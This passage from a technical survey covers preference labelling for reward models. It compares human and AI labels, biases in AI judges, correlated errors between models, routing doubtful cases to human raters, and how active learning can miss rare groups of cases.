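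On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 0.72 with synthetic data and 0.59 with $13,000 of human data. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 0.41 with no human data to 0.20 after 230 human examples, and took about 6,000 examples to recover.

Splitting $13,000 between the sources didn't help either. Average win rates were nearly always lower than with the better source alone. In every split, at least 95% of the money went to human labels, and examples weren't assigned to people based on which most needed a human label. The result therefore doesn't count against the targeted mixing in the next section.

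In the synthetic data, an AI model wrote the prompts and responses as well as the labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the labelling. The assumed price of $1.30 per human example is also probably too low for HelpSteer3, because several people judged each pair. A higher price would strengthen the case for synthetic data at low budgets, and human data would then need more than $13,000 to catch up on helpfulness.

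The win rates may favour synthetic data, because an AI model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the comparisons. To check its judgements, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. Samples of 50 are too small to settle much, but they give no sign that the judge's choices differed greatly from people's.

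Human datasets also differed greatly. Training on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, left all three models with lower helpfulness win rates than before training. Reddit votes depend on humor and visibility as well as usefulness. Filtering the posts by topic and score did not fix the problem.

The summary task results are part of a broader case for AI labels. People are inconsistent too. Annotators in Anthropic's early preference data agreed with one another about 63% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people around 65% of the time, by an earlier estimate. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at annotating text. AI judges are well suited to such tasks, which have written definitions and short texts. They can also apply the same instruction to every pair in a large dataset without tiring or rushing.

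However, consistency helps only when the judge is right. As with pseudo-labels, an error that recurs in every similar case does more harm than scattered errors.

### What sways an AI judge

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured recurring errors of this kind in 18 judges, seven of which were reward models. They took human-labelled pairs of responses and added an irrelevant cue in favour of the worse response. For example, they rewrote the worse response to sound more confident and the better one to sound less confident. For most types of cue, a strong AI model then checked that the better response was still better. The researchers counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong when the cue was added.

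Across 12 types of cue, the share of correct verdicts that models abandoned ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus, a small model built for judging. Length, attractive formatting and the order of the responses had the largest effects. Qwen3-8B abandoned 46% of its correct verdicts when the worse response came first, which is why Banerjee and colleagues randomised the order. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models tested changed 11% of their correct verdicts overall, but more than 20% when the cue was formatting.

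A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs poorly predicted how well it resisted the cues. One reward model from the RewardBench 2 project was right on 83.1% of the unaltered pairs and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model on 83.0%, but the cues overturned 23% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11% of the second's.

For the best judges, these percentages overstate the bias. The same Skywork model changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be chance. Many of those changes reflected instability on close pairs rather than bias. Prometheus changed 1,251 verdicts from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

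The examples in a judge's prompt can also bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos. When one or two of the four worked examples in its prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. With three acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers in one dataset where people accepted 56.5%, and 83% in another where people accepted 63.5%. The study used one small judge and 200 answers per dataset, and only one set of examples had three acceptances. Still, developers who put human-labelled examples in their prompts, as the Skywork project does, have reason to check the balance of those examples.

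An AI judge can also miss errors because it isn't shown the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages didn't give the cost, although one of them did. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but flagged the error once it could read the passages.

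A more capable judge did not make up for missing source passages. On a collection of such answers, Kumar and colleagues scored judges by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. The strongest judge scored 0.217 without the source passages, and a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with them. The researchers work for a company, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, but this finding doesn't depend on the theory. A panel of judges will also tend to miss the same errors if the developer leaves the source passages out of every judge's prompt, however different the models are.

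### How much models' mistakes overlap

Using a judge from another company seems a sensible precaution because it should make different mistakes. Two 2025 studies tested this assumption on questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Whatever the cause, shared errors make a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

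Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then marked models' answers against those of another model, the judge. Suppose the judge gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right and a weaker model gets 600 right. Both are right on 560 questions and both are wrong on 160. If they chose the same wrong answer on a third of those 160, the judge would accept 53 wrong answers and give the weaker model a score of 613. If they did so on 60%, it would accept 96 and the score would be 656. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they marked wrong. Real judges may do somewhat better, because it can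 be easier to recognise a right answer than to produce it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure, CAPA, therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

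Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option if they had the same accuracies but were otherwise independent, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other options. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 0.813. If observed agreement is 0.87, CAPA is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.30. A CAPA of 0 means that the models' mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that the models always agree.

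In the first experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine AI judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

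In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been fine-tuned for the task. On average, training raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the smaller models' accuracy was 79.2%. A model trained on imperfect AI labels can therefore become more accurate than the model that supplied them. The gains were bigger when the two models' mistakes overlapped less, though much of that relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for the initial gap in accuracy.

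They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks they used, overlap increased with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. If it continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but the policy will share a larger proportion of them. The trend would also weaken the theoretical argument for delta learning, because the stronger of two teachers would tend to share more of a capable student's errors than the weaker one.

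Neither study measured judgements of open-ended chat responses, where there is often no correct answer to compare with. Both used models released by mid-2025. The studies show a correlation between capability and overlap but do not establish its cause.

### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

An example shows how much the overlap between AI judges' mistakes matters. Two judges label the same 1,000 comparisons, and each is right on 800. In one case their mistakes are independent, and in the other they share 150 of their 200 mistakes.

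| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 750 |
| Judges disagree | 320 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Agreed labels that are right | 94% | 83% |

The judges in the second case agree on 90% of comparisons instead of 68%, but the labels they agree on are right only 83% of the time, compared with 80% for either judge alone. The second judge therefore adds little, even though the higher agreement makes the pair look more dependable.

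A developer can't detect this from the agreement rate alone. Two judges that were each 94.7% accurate and made independent mistakes would also agree on 90% of comparisons, and more than 99% of their agreed labels would be right. To tell these situations apart, the developer needs labels from a source that doesn't share the judges' mistakes, such as people who have checked the facts. The same applies to the 92% agreement among Banerjee and colleagues' 32 votes, which all came from one model.

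A developer might also have a person settle every disagreement. If the person is always right, they make 320 checks with the independent judges, and 40 wrong labels remain in the data. With the judges that share mistakes, they make only 100 checks, but 150 wrong labels remain.

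## Sending people only the doubtful cases

Routing means deciding case by case whether a person or an AI judge supplies the label. A developer who has a person settle every disagreement between two AI judges is already using a form of it. Both routing and active selection use human labels on chosen cases, but active selection leaves the remaining cases out of the training data, while routing gives them AI labels. The reward model is then trained on any mistakes in those labels.

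How well this works depends on how many of the AI's errors reach a person and on how many of those the person corrects. Most research on routing has focused on the first.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest router compares the AI judge's confidence c with a threshold λ:

label = the judge's choice if c ≥ λ, otherwise a person's choice

If the judge is well calibrated, setting λ to 0.9 should keep errors to at most 10% of its accepted labels, but judges tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4-turbo picked the response people preferred on 72% of pairs in one dataset, while its confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the 0.9 rule to four open models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, and found that 18% to 25% of the accepted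 labels were wrong.

Some of this false confidence comes from the order of the responses. SCOPE therefore has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averages the two probabilities. If response A gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is 0.55 and SCOPE does not accept the judge's label. Averaging does not remove other biases. A judge that favours long answers, for example, will favour the longer one in both orders.

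SCOPE then uses human-labelled pairs to choose the threshold. The developer sets a limit α on the share of accepted labels that may be wrong. For each possible threshold, let m be the number of labelled pairs it would accept and k the number of those the judge got wrong. A threshold qualifies if

k ≤ α·m − 1

and SCOPE uses the one that accepts the most pairs. With α = 0.1, a threshold that accepts 500 pairs may let through up to 49 errors. Subtracting 1 allows for the possibility that the judge gets the next, unlabelled pair wrong.

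This kept errors just under the limit in every test, but the judges often left many pairs unlabelled. With a 10% limit on MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 54% of the pairs and Qwen2.5-7B labelled 25%. With a 5% limit they labelled 7% and 2%, so people would have had to label nearly all the pairs. On the original RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, they labelled between 59% and 98% of pairs at the 10% limit.

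The same percentage limit on errors can allow different numbers of wrong labels, depending on which pairs are counted. SCOPE limits errors as a share of the pairs the AI labels, while *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits them as a share of all pairs, including those the judges decline. If the AI labels 500 of 1,000 pairs, a 10% limit allows about 50 wrong labels under SCOPE and about 100 under Cheng and colleagues' method, which is 20% of the labels the AI supplied.

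Cheng and colleagues have several models vote as judges. Some models' scores stay close to the middle of the scale, so under a shared threshold these models never vote. The researchers therefore first estimate a separate threshold for each judge, then raise or lower all the thresholds in proportion until the panel as a whole meets the limit.

Like the conformal intervals described earlier, these guarantees hold only on average and only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested somewhat unfamiliar cases by setting thresholds on responses from one group of chat models and applying them to responses from another. Agreement with people still reached the target level in more than 90% of runs, as intended. A policy in training would be a harder test because its responses keep changing.

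Even when a guarantee holds, a 10% error limit on a million accepted labels allows up to 100,000 wrong ones, and no person will see any of them.

### Routers that learn where people help

A threshold on the judge's confidence takes no account of the person, but sending a case to someone helps only if they are more likely than the judge to get it right. On a question of taste, there may be no right answer. Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem "learning to defer". *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions. The first uses only the AI's confidence. The second also trains a model of human error and compares its estimate with the AI's confidence. The third trains the AI and the routing score together, so that the AI can specialise in the cases it will keep.

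*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned router to decide which preference pairs get human labels and which get AI labels. The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with both kinds of label, and trained reward models on many mixes of the two. They then fitted a second model to predict how well a reward model would perform based on the kinds of pairs that had human labels in its training mix. The router chooses the mix with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on such a mix did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern benefited most from human labels.

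Unlike a confidence threshold, this kind of router can send a person a pair on which the AI judge is confidently wrong, provided that human labels have helped with similar pairs before. But the router depends on the benchmark used to train it. If the benchmark contains no drug interactions, the router can't learn that people are needed there.

Other methods, such as *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), count every human label as correct instead of estimating human accuracy. *HyPAC* uses two thresholds to divide cases among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 79% compared with using experts for everything, with errors below 5%. The proof that its thresholds are the cheapest valid ones also assumes that sending more cases to people never increases errors. These assumptions are reasonable for mathematics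 problems with an answer key, but much less so for judgements that people often get wrong.

A router can also be a second AI that looks for mistakes in the first one's labels. *ACT as Human* (2025) had GPT-4o criticise its own labels and sent the most suspect ones to people. With a perfect critic, people would need to check only as many labels as were wrong. GPT-4o missed some of the wrong labels, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly worse on all six datasets. Adding 10% to the human budget nearly closed the gap on four of them. Self-criticism costs little to run, but a critic that shares the labeller's weaknesses will tend to miss its mistakes.

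### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), report one of the largest savings from routing. Their method matched the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the labels. It finds doubtful labels by training a reward model on all the AI labels and looking for the ones the model fails to fit.

GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model trains on those labels, and the researchers then compute for each pair

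gap = r(response GPT-4o chose) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

A large positive gap means that the label fits a pattern found in many other labels. A negative gap means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher even though it trained on the opposite label. When the researchers sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest, they get a curve that drops steeply, flattens out and drops steeply again. They call the first bend the elbow and the second the knee. If the elbow is at a gap of 2, the method treats the pairs as follows:

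| Gap | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | Keep GPT-4o's label |
| From 2 down to the knee | Keep GPT-4o's label, but leave out the pairs nearest the knee |
| From the knee down to −2 | People label pairs, starting from −2, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −2 | Reverse GPT-4o's label without human review |

The next reward model trains on the retained AI labels and the human labels, with each human label repeated four times to give it more weight. The cycle then starts again. Xu and colleagues did this on a random quarter of each dataset, with human labels for 4% of that quarter per round. Six rounds therefore use human labels for 24% of the quarter, or 6% of the whole dataset, which is about 9,700 of the 161,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The final reward model then labels the entire dataset.

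People also check a sample of the pairs above the elbow to catch any gross misunderstanding of the task. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, at most about 160 pairs, so it could easily miss an error that affects one pair in 200.

The table shows how often policies trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the same model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reddit summaries |
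|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling, but with about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, a two-point difference is close to what chance could produce. Its lead over human labelling of randomly chosen examples on the first dataset is much less likely to be due to chance.

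However, the researchers used labels already in the datasets instead of collecting new ones from people, and they changed many of these labels first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the label on every pair where the model scored the rejected response higher. This reversed 25% of the labels in the helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20% in the summary data. They treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment, including the "all human" row above.

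Both datasets contain many mistakes, and the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, since policies trained on the altered labels had higher win rates than policies trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0% on the first dataset, and 60.2% against 59.4% on the second). But the reversals also made the "human" agree with a reward model on practically every pair, so any judgement too subtle or unusual for a reward model to learn had disappeared before the test began. This helps explain how the final reward model reached 92% accuracy on data that originally contained so many mistakes. The experiment shows that 6% of the labels, with GPT-4o's help, are enough to reproduce labels that match a reward model's. It did not test whether 6% is enough to reproduce people's own judgements.

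Xu and colleagues explain that mistaken human labels would otherwise get mixed up with the hard pairs that the method sends to people. A developer who used RLTHF with real annotators would face that problem.

The savings also depend heavily on how the AI labels are handled. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out the pairs near the knee, the same number of human labels raised accuracy only to 75.8%. As with the mathematics problems in the CARE experiments, correcting some labels helped little while many other wrong labels stayed in the data.

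Like the Skywork project's filter, RLTHF keeps the AI judge's consistent errors, because the reward model learns them too. It can also reverse correct labels. Suppose GPT-4o almost always prefers the longer of two answers about drug doses, whichever dose is right, but correctly chooses the shorter one in a few pairs. Those few labels contradict the pattern, so their gaps may fall below −2, and RLTHF would then reverse them without anyone checking them.

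### A test with real people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives much better evidence about the human side of routing, because its results come from paid raters. Crowdworkers without fact-checking training judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the correct answer for each sentence.

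The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that researchers at Google DeepMind had trained to search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and rate it. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common rating became its answer, and the share of outputs with that rating became its confidence. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, people rated the sentence, and their majority vote replaced the AI's answer.

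| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routed, people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routed, people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

In the last row, people saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or its rating.

Routing beat the AI alone even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. It worked because the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points on the doubtful sentences, while people's fell by only 9. The gain was small but statistically significant, at 1.6 points, or about 31 sentences.

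The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using results on the same 1,918 sentences, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high for new data. They used the same threshold for the 91.3%, so the extra two points come entirely from better human ratings on the same 280 sentences. The evidence may not account for all of that improvement, because the assisted study was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones, and practised raters in a later wave reached 90.3% with no help.

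### Seen and unseen errors

Jain and colleagues don't report where the remaining errors lie, but we can work it out from their percentages. The AI alone was wrong on 12.3% of 1,918 sentences, or about 236. It was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 doubtful ones, or about 111. That leaves about 125 errors among the 1,638 sentences that routing gives to the AI. People without help were wrong on 28.7% of the 280 doubtful sentences, or about 80.

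The table extends this calculation to the other cases. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The last row is hypothetical.

| Who rated the 280 doubtful sentences | Overall accuracy | Errors no person sees | Errors on sentences people rated | Share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 89.3% | 125 | 80 | 61% |
| Practised people without help | 90.3% | 125 | 61 | 67% |
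| People shown evidence | 91.3% | 125 | 43 | 74% |
| People who are always right | 93.5% | 125 | 0 | 100% |

The error rate is 29% on the sentences that people rated without help and 7.6% on the ones they never saw. Yet 61% of the errors are among the unseen sentences, because there are almost six times as many of them. If e is the human error rate on routed sentences, then

share unseen = 125 / (125 + 280·e)

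Better human work lowers e, which makes the whole system more accurate. It also pushes the unseen share towards 100%, because people's work on the 280 sentences doesn't change the 125 errors elsewhere. Oversight improves on only one sentence in seven, but a developer who followed the quality of the human ratings would see it rise from 71% to 84.5% and might reasonably think that oversight was improving overall.

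Sending more sentences to the same people would not solve this. If their majority vote was right on 80.6% of all the sentences and 71.3% of the doubtful ones, it was right on about 82% of the rest. The AI was right on 92% of those, so sending them to people too would have replaced its 125 errors with about 290. (An appendix to the paper gives the majority vote's overall accuracy as 84.7%, which would still mean about 210 errors.) Routing improved on the AI only at thresholds below 0.74. This is also a counterexample to HyPAC's assumption that sending more cases to people never increases errors.

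People were able to find the 125 errors. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the experiment could not have counted the errors without them. In ordinary use, nobody would have rated those sentences, and a developer would have had to check a sample of them to know whether they contained 125 errors or 25.

The AI in this experiment was built on a 2024 model, and a current one would very likely make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The share of mistakes that people don't see could still rise or fall. It would fall if the AI's confidence better predicted its errors, and rise if the AI made fewer mistakes but was more certain of those it still made.

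### How accurate people are on routed cases

Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people as well. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of a set of chat comparisons. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the pairs that the AI judges were confident enough to label, and 82% did on the pairs the judges declined. The researchers see this as encouraging, since it suggests that the judges decline pairs that really are subjective. But it also means that when those pairs are sent to a person, the label is more likely to depend on who is asked.

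Treating human labels as correct therefore hides errors where they are most frequent. Jain and colleagues' routed system has an error rate of 10.7%, but counting only the AI's 125 mistakes and leaving out the 80 human ones would put it at 6.5%.

Routing can also make people less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiment, 226 people each sorted 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". A router had passed all of these images to people. Some participants saw a balanced set and others saw a set dominated by one type. Those with the lopsided sets were less accurate, and the loss was on the type they saw most of, whether that was smooth or non-smooth.

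This is the reverse of what happens to airport screeners, who miss weapons because weapons are rare. Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a roughly even mix of answers and started to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one. That explanation comes from exploratory analysis and needs a proper test. The lopsided sets are realistic. In a separate test on chest X-rays, where collapsed lungs made up 3% of the training cases, routers that referred 10% of all scans referred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

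When people compare two responses, a developer can avoid the problem by randomising which comes first. That doesn't work when people are asked whether an AI's label is right, and a good router will by design send them many wrong labels.

### Advice that misleads

People struggle with routed cases, and showing them what the AI found may not help, because the AI is least reliable on these cases. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on separate groups of people. The table shows how accurate individual ratings of the 280 doubtful sentences were with some of these kinds of help.

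| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and rating | 69.8% |
| Two AI arguments, one for each verdict | 64.9% |

Only the search results with quotations gave a statistically significant improvement over no help. When the AI's reasoning and rating were added, people did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. On the sentences it got wrong, seeing its reasoning and rating cut the odds that a person would answer correctly by about half. The average in the table doesn't show this harm, because 69.8% is still above the 67.3% for no help.

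This over-reliance undermines the purpose of routing. When someone copies the AI's mistake, the dataset gains a label that counts as human but contains the error the person was supposed to catch. The researchers had warned participants that the information could be misleading and labelled the AI's ratings as possibly incorrect. They also tried doubling the hourly pay of people who reached 80% accuracy. The bonus made unassisted people more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's rating.

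Showing people the quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, avoided the problem. On the sentences the AI got wrong, they did at least as well as people with no assistance. They benefited from the AI's search but still had to reach their own conclusion.

This advantage disappeared in the later wave, when many of the raters had experience of fact-checking tasks. Their unassisted accuracy on the doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's rating and its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A developer who tested this full display on new raters would have found it harmless on average, and could have kept using it while it made experienced raters less accurate.

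## Whether fewer labels leave rare and hard cases uncovered

Routing lets an AI's confident errors into the training data because no person checks them. Active selection can also preserve a reward model's confident errors, by never collecting the labels that would correct them. Many acquisition rules request labels where the current model is unsure, so they skip any group of cases the model is confidently wrong about. Without labels from that group, the next model makes the same mistake just as confidently, and the rule skips the group again. A bigger budget doesn't help, because the rule requests the extra labels for other cases.

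The doubtful step is the one about training, since labels on one kind of case often improve a model's predictions about another.

### A group that never gets a label

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, constructed a small example in which the mistake survives any number of labels. The cases lie along a line, and the model can only choose a cut-off. It marks everything to the left of the cut-off minus and everything to the right plus. The cases form four groups:

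| Group, from the left | Share of cases | True label | Cut-off found by selection | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Minus | Right | Right |
| 2 | 5% | Plus | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 5% | Left half minus, right half plus | Right | Left half wrong |
| 4 | 45% | Plus | Right | Right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The process starts with a few random labels, which may well all come from the two big groups. The first cut-off then falls between them, inside group 3. The rule requests a label for the case nearest the cut-off, so its first choice and every later one come from group 3. These labels locate the change from minus to plus within group 3 more and more precisely. Group 2 never gets a label, and the model stays confident that all of it is minus. *DEUCE* (2025) calls this the missed cluster effect and credits Schütze and colleagues with first recognising it, in a 2006 study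 of text classification.

More random labels at the start would make this failure unlikely for a group as big as group 2. The chance of missing the group is 36% with twenty random labels and 0.6% with a hundred. But if a group makes up only 0.1% of the data, the chance of missing it is still 37% with a thousand random labels.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a safer method. It keeps every cut-off that fits the labels so far and requests a label whenever any of them disagree about a case. If the labels are inconsistent, it keeps every cut-off whose error rate is close to the lowest. In the example, cut-offs anywhere between the two big groups remain possible and disagree about group 2, so the method requests labels for that group's cases. An ensemble roughly imitates this method, but it fails when its members are too similar.

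The theory also limits how many labels a safe method can save. With perfectly consistent labels, about 20 well-chosen labels can replace a million random ones on a problem like this one. But if even the best model disagrees with a share ν of the labels, then on the hardest data no method can get close to that model's accuracy while reducing the number of labels by a factor much greater than 1/ν, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best possible reward model disagreed with a quarter of people's choices, the limit would be about fourfold. Real data may be easier, so this doesn't contradict the larger savings that researchers have reported.

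### Unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls confident errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns", and points out that the usual selection rules target only known unknowns. Its main example is a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid those pages. Fewer than one page in a thousand contained hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a person checking random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it marked harmless, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it marked hateful.

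The researchers instead paid crowdworkers to search the web for pages that would fool the classifier. Workers earned a cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for an error, with the highest payments for errors the classifier made with the most confidence. The classifier misclassified 27% of the pages they submitted, compared with 9% in an ordinary check that sampled pages evenly across confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%.

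A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages the classifier had marked harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the ordinary check were borderline cases. In an early version of the task, the workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers therefore had to make finding missed hate speech a separate task. The workers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

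Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated part of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In their example, a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats can separate them by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog a cat. Their method takes only a model's confident predictions and groups cases with similar features and confidence. A person checks one case from each group. The method then directs most further checks to groups where errors have turned up, and reserves some for groups that have had few checks.

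The search can outperform random checking only if errors cluster and the available features distinguish them from correct predictions. For example, if an answer with the right drug dose and one with the wrong dose have the same embedding, the embedding cannot be used to tell them apart.

### A direct test

Those studies used older classifiers. A pretrained language model might already represent a neglected group well enough to avoid the problem. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested this with DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model, by leaving known groups out of the starting labels.

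One task was to find hate speech about religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The starting labels covered 50 such comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. The acquisition rule then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds. It had to find hate speech about the seven other groups, such as Jews, Christians and atheists, without any starting examples. The other task was to find articles about world affairs or sport, which together made up 1% of a news collection. The starting labels included no articles about sport.

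The table gives averages over 25 runs. F1 combines the share of target texts the model flagged with the share of flagged texts that were targets. The dropout rule picks the texts on which Monte Carlo dropout shows the most disagreement. Discriminative active learning trains a second model to distinguish labelled from unlabelled texts, then picks the unlabelled texts that look least like the labelled ones.

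| Selection rule | Sports articles found | News F1 | Hate speech found, omitted groups | Hate speech found, Muslims | Hate speech F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 0.41 | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confident | 90% | 0.73 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Dropout disagreement | 87% | 0.68 | 9% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative | 91% | 0.63 | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

On the news task, every active rule did much better than random choice on the omitted group. On the hate speech task, the least-confident rule did far worse, and the dropout rule also did worse. Much of the difference doesn't show up in the F1 scores. Neither random nor discriminative selection had a significantly worse F1 than the best method, yet discriminative selection found more than three times as much hate speech about the omitted groups as random selection did.

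Silcock and Löwe give the expected explanation, that the model confidently classed comments about the omitted groups as harmless, so the rule rarely chose them. Their counts only partly support this. The least-confident rule picked about 27 hateful comments about the omitted groups, while 1,000 random comments would contain about eight. It also found much less of the hate speech about Muslims than random choice did, and only 5% of all hate speech even when the starting labels covered every group. Missing labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on so many borderline comments may have led the model to flag too little hate speech overall.

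The test also used the most extreme form of biased start, and every method did poorly on hate speech, where fewer than one in five flagged comments were hateful. But it shows that a rule can select more examples of a neglected group for labelling than random choice would and still produce a model that finds fewer of them.

Silcock and Löwe suggest that the tasks differed because the news classifier was already accurate enough to learn about sport from the first few labels. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) gives a more general condition. In its example, biased selection did no harm when the model could represent the true pattern, but worsened predictions on new cases when it couldn't. Dasgupta and Hsu's example fits the second case, because no single cut-off is right for all four groups. In Das and colleagues' example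 of the odd prompt, the model could represent the truth, and selection by uncertainty found the prompt almost immediately.

Some evidence also suggests that selecting examples by uncertainty needn't distort a dataset. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) found no imbalance between classes in the examples that an entropy rule selected for two simple text classifiers. However, a dataset can have the right balance of hateful and harmless comments and still contain almost none about a particular religion.

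### Looking for rare cases on purpose

Active selection can also be the only practical way to find rare cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for harmful content. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

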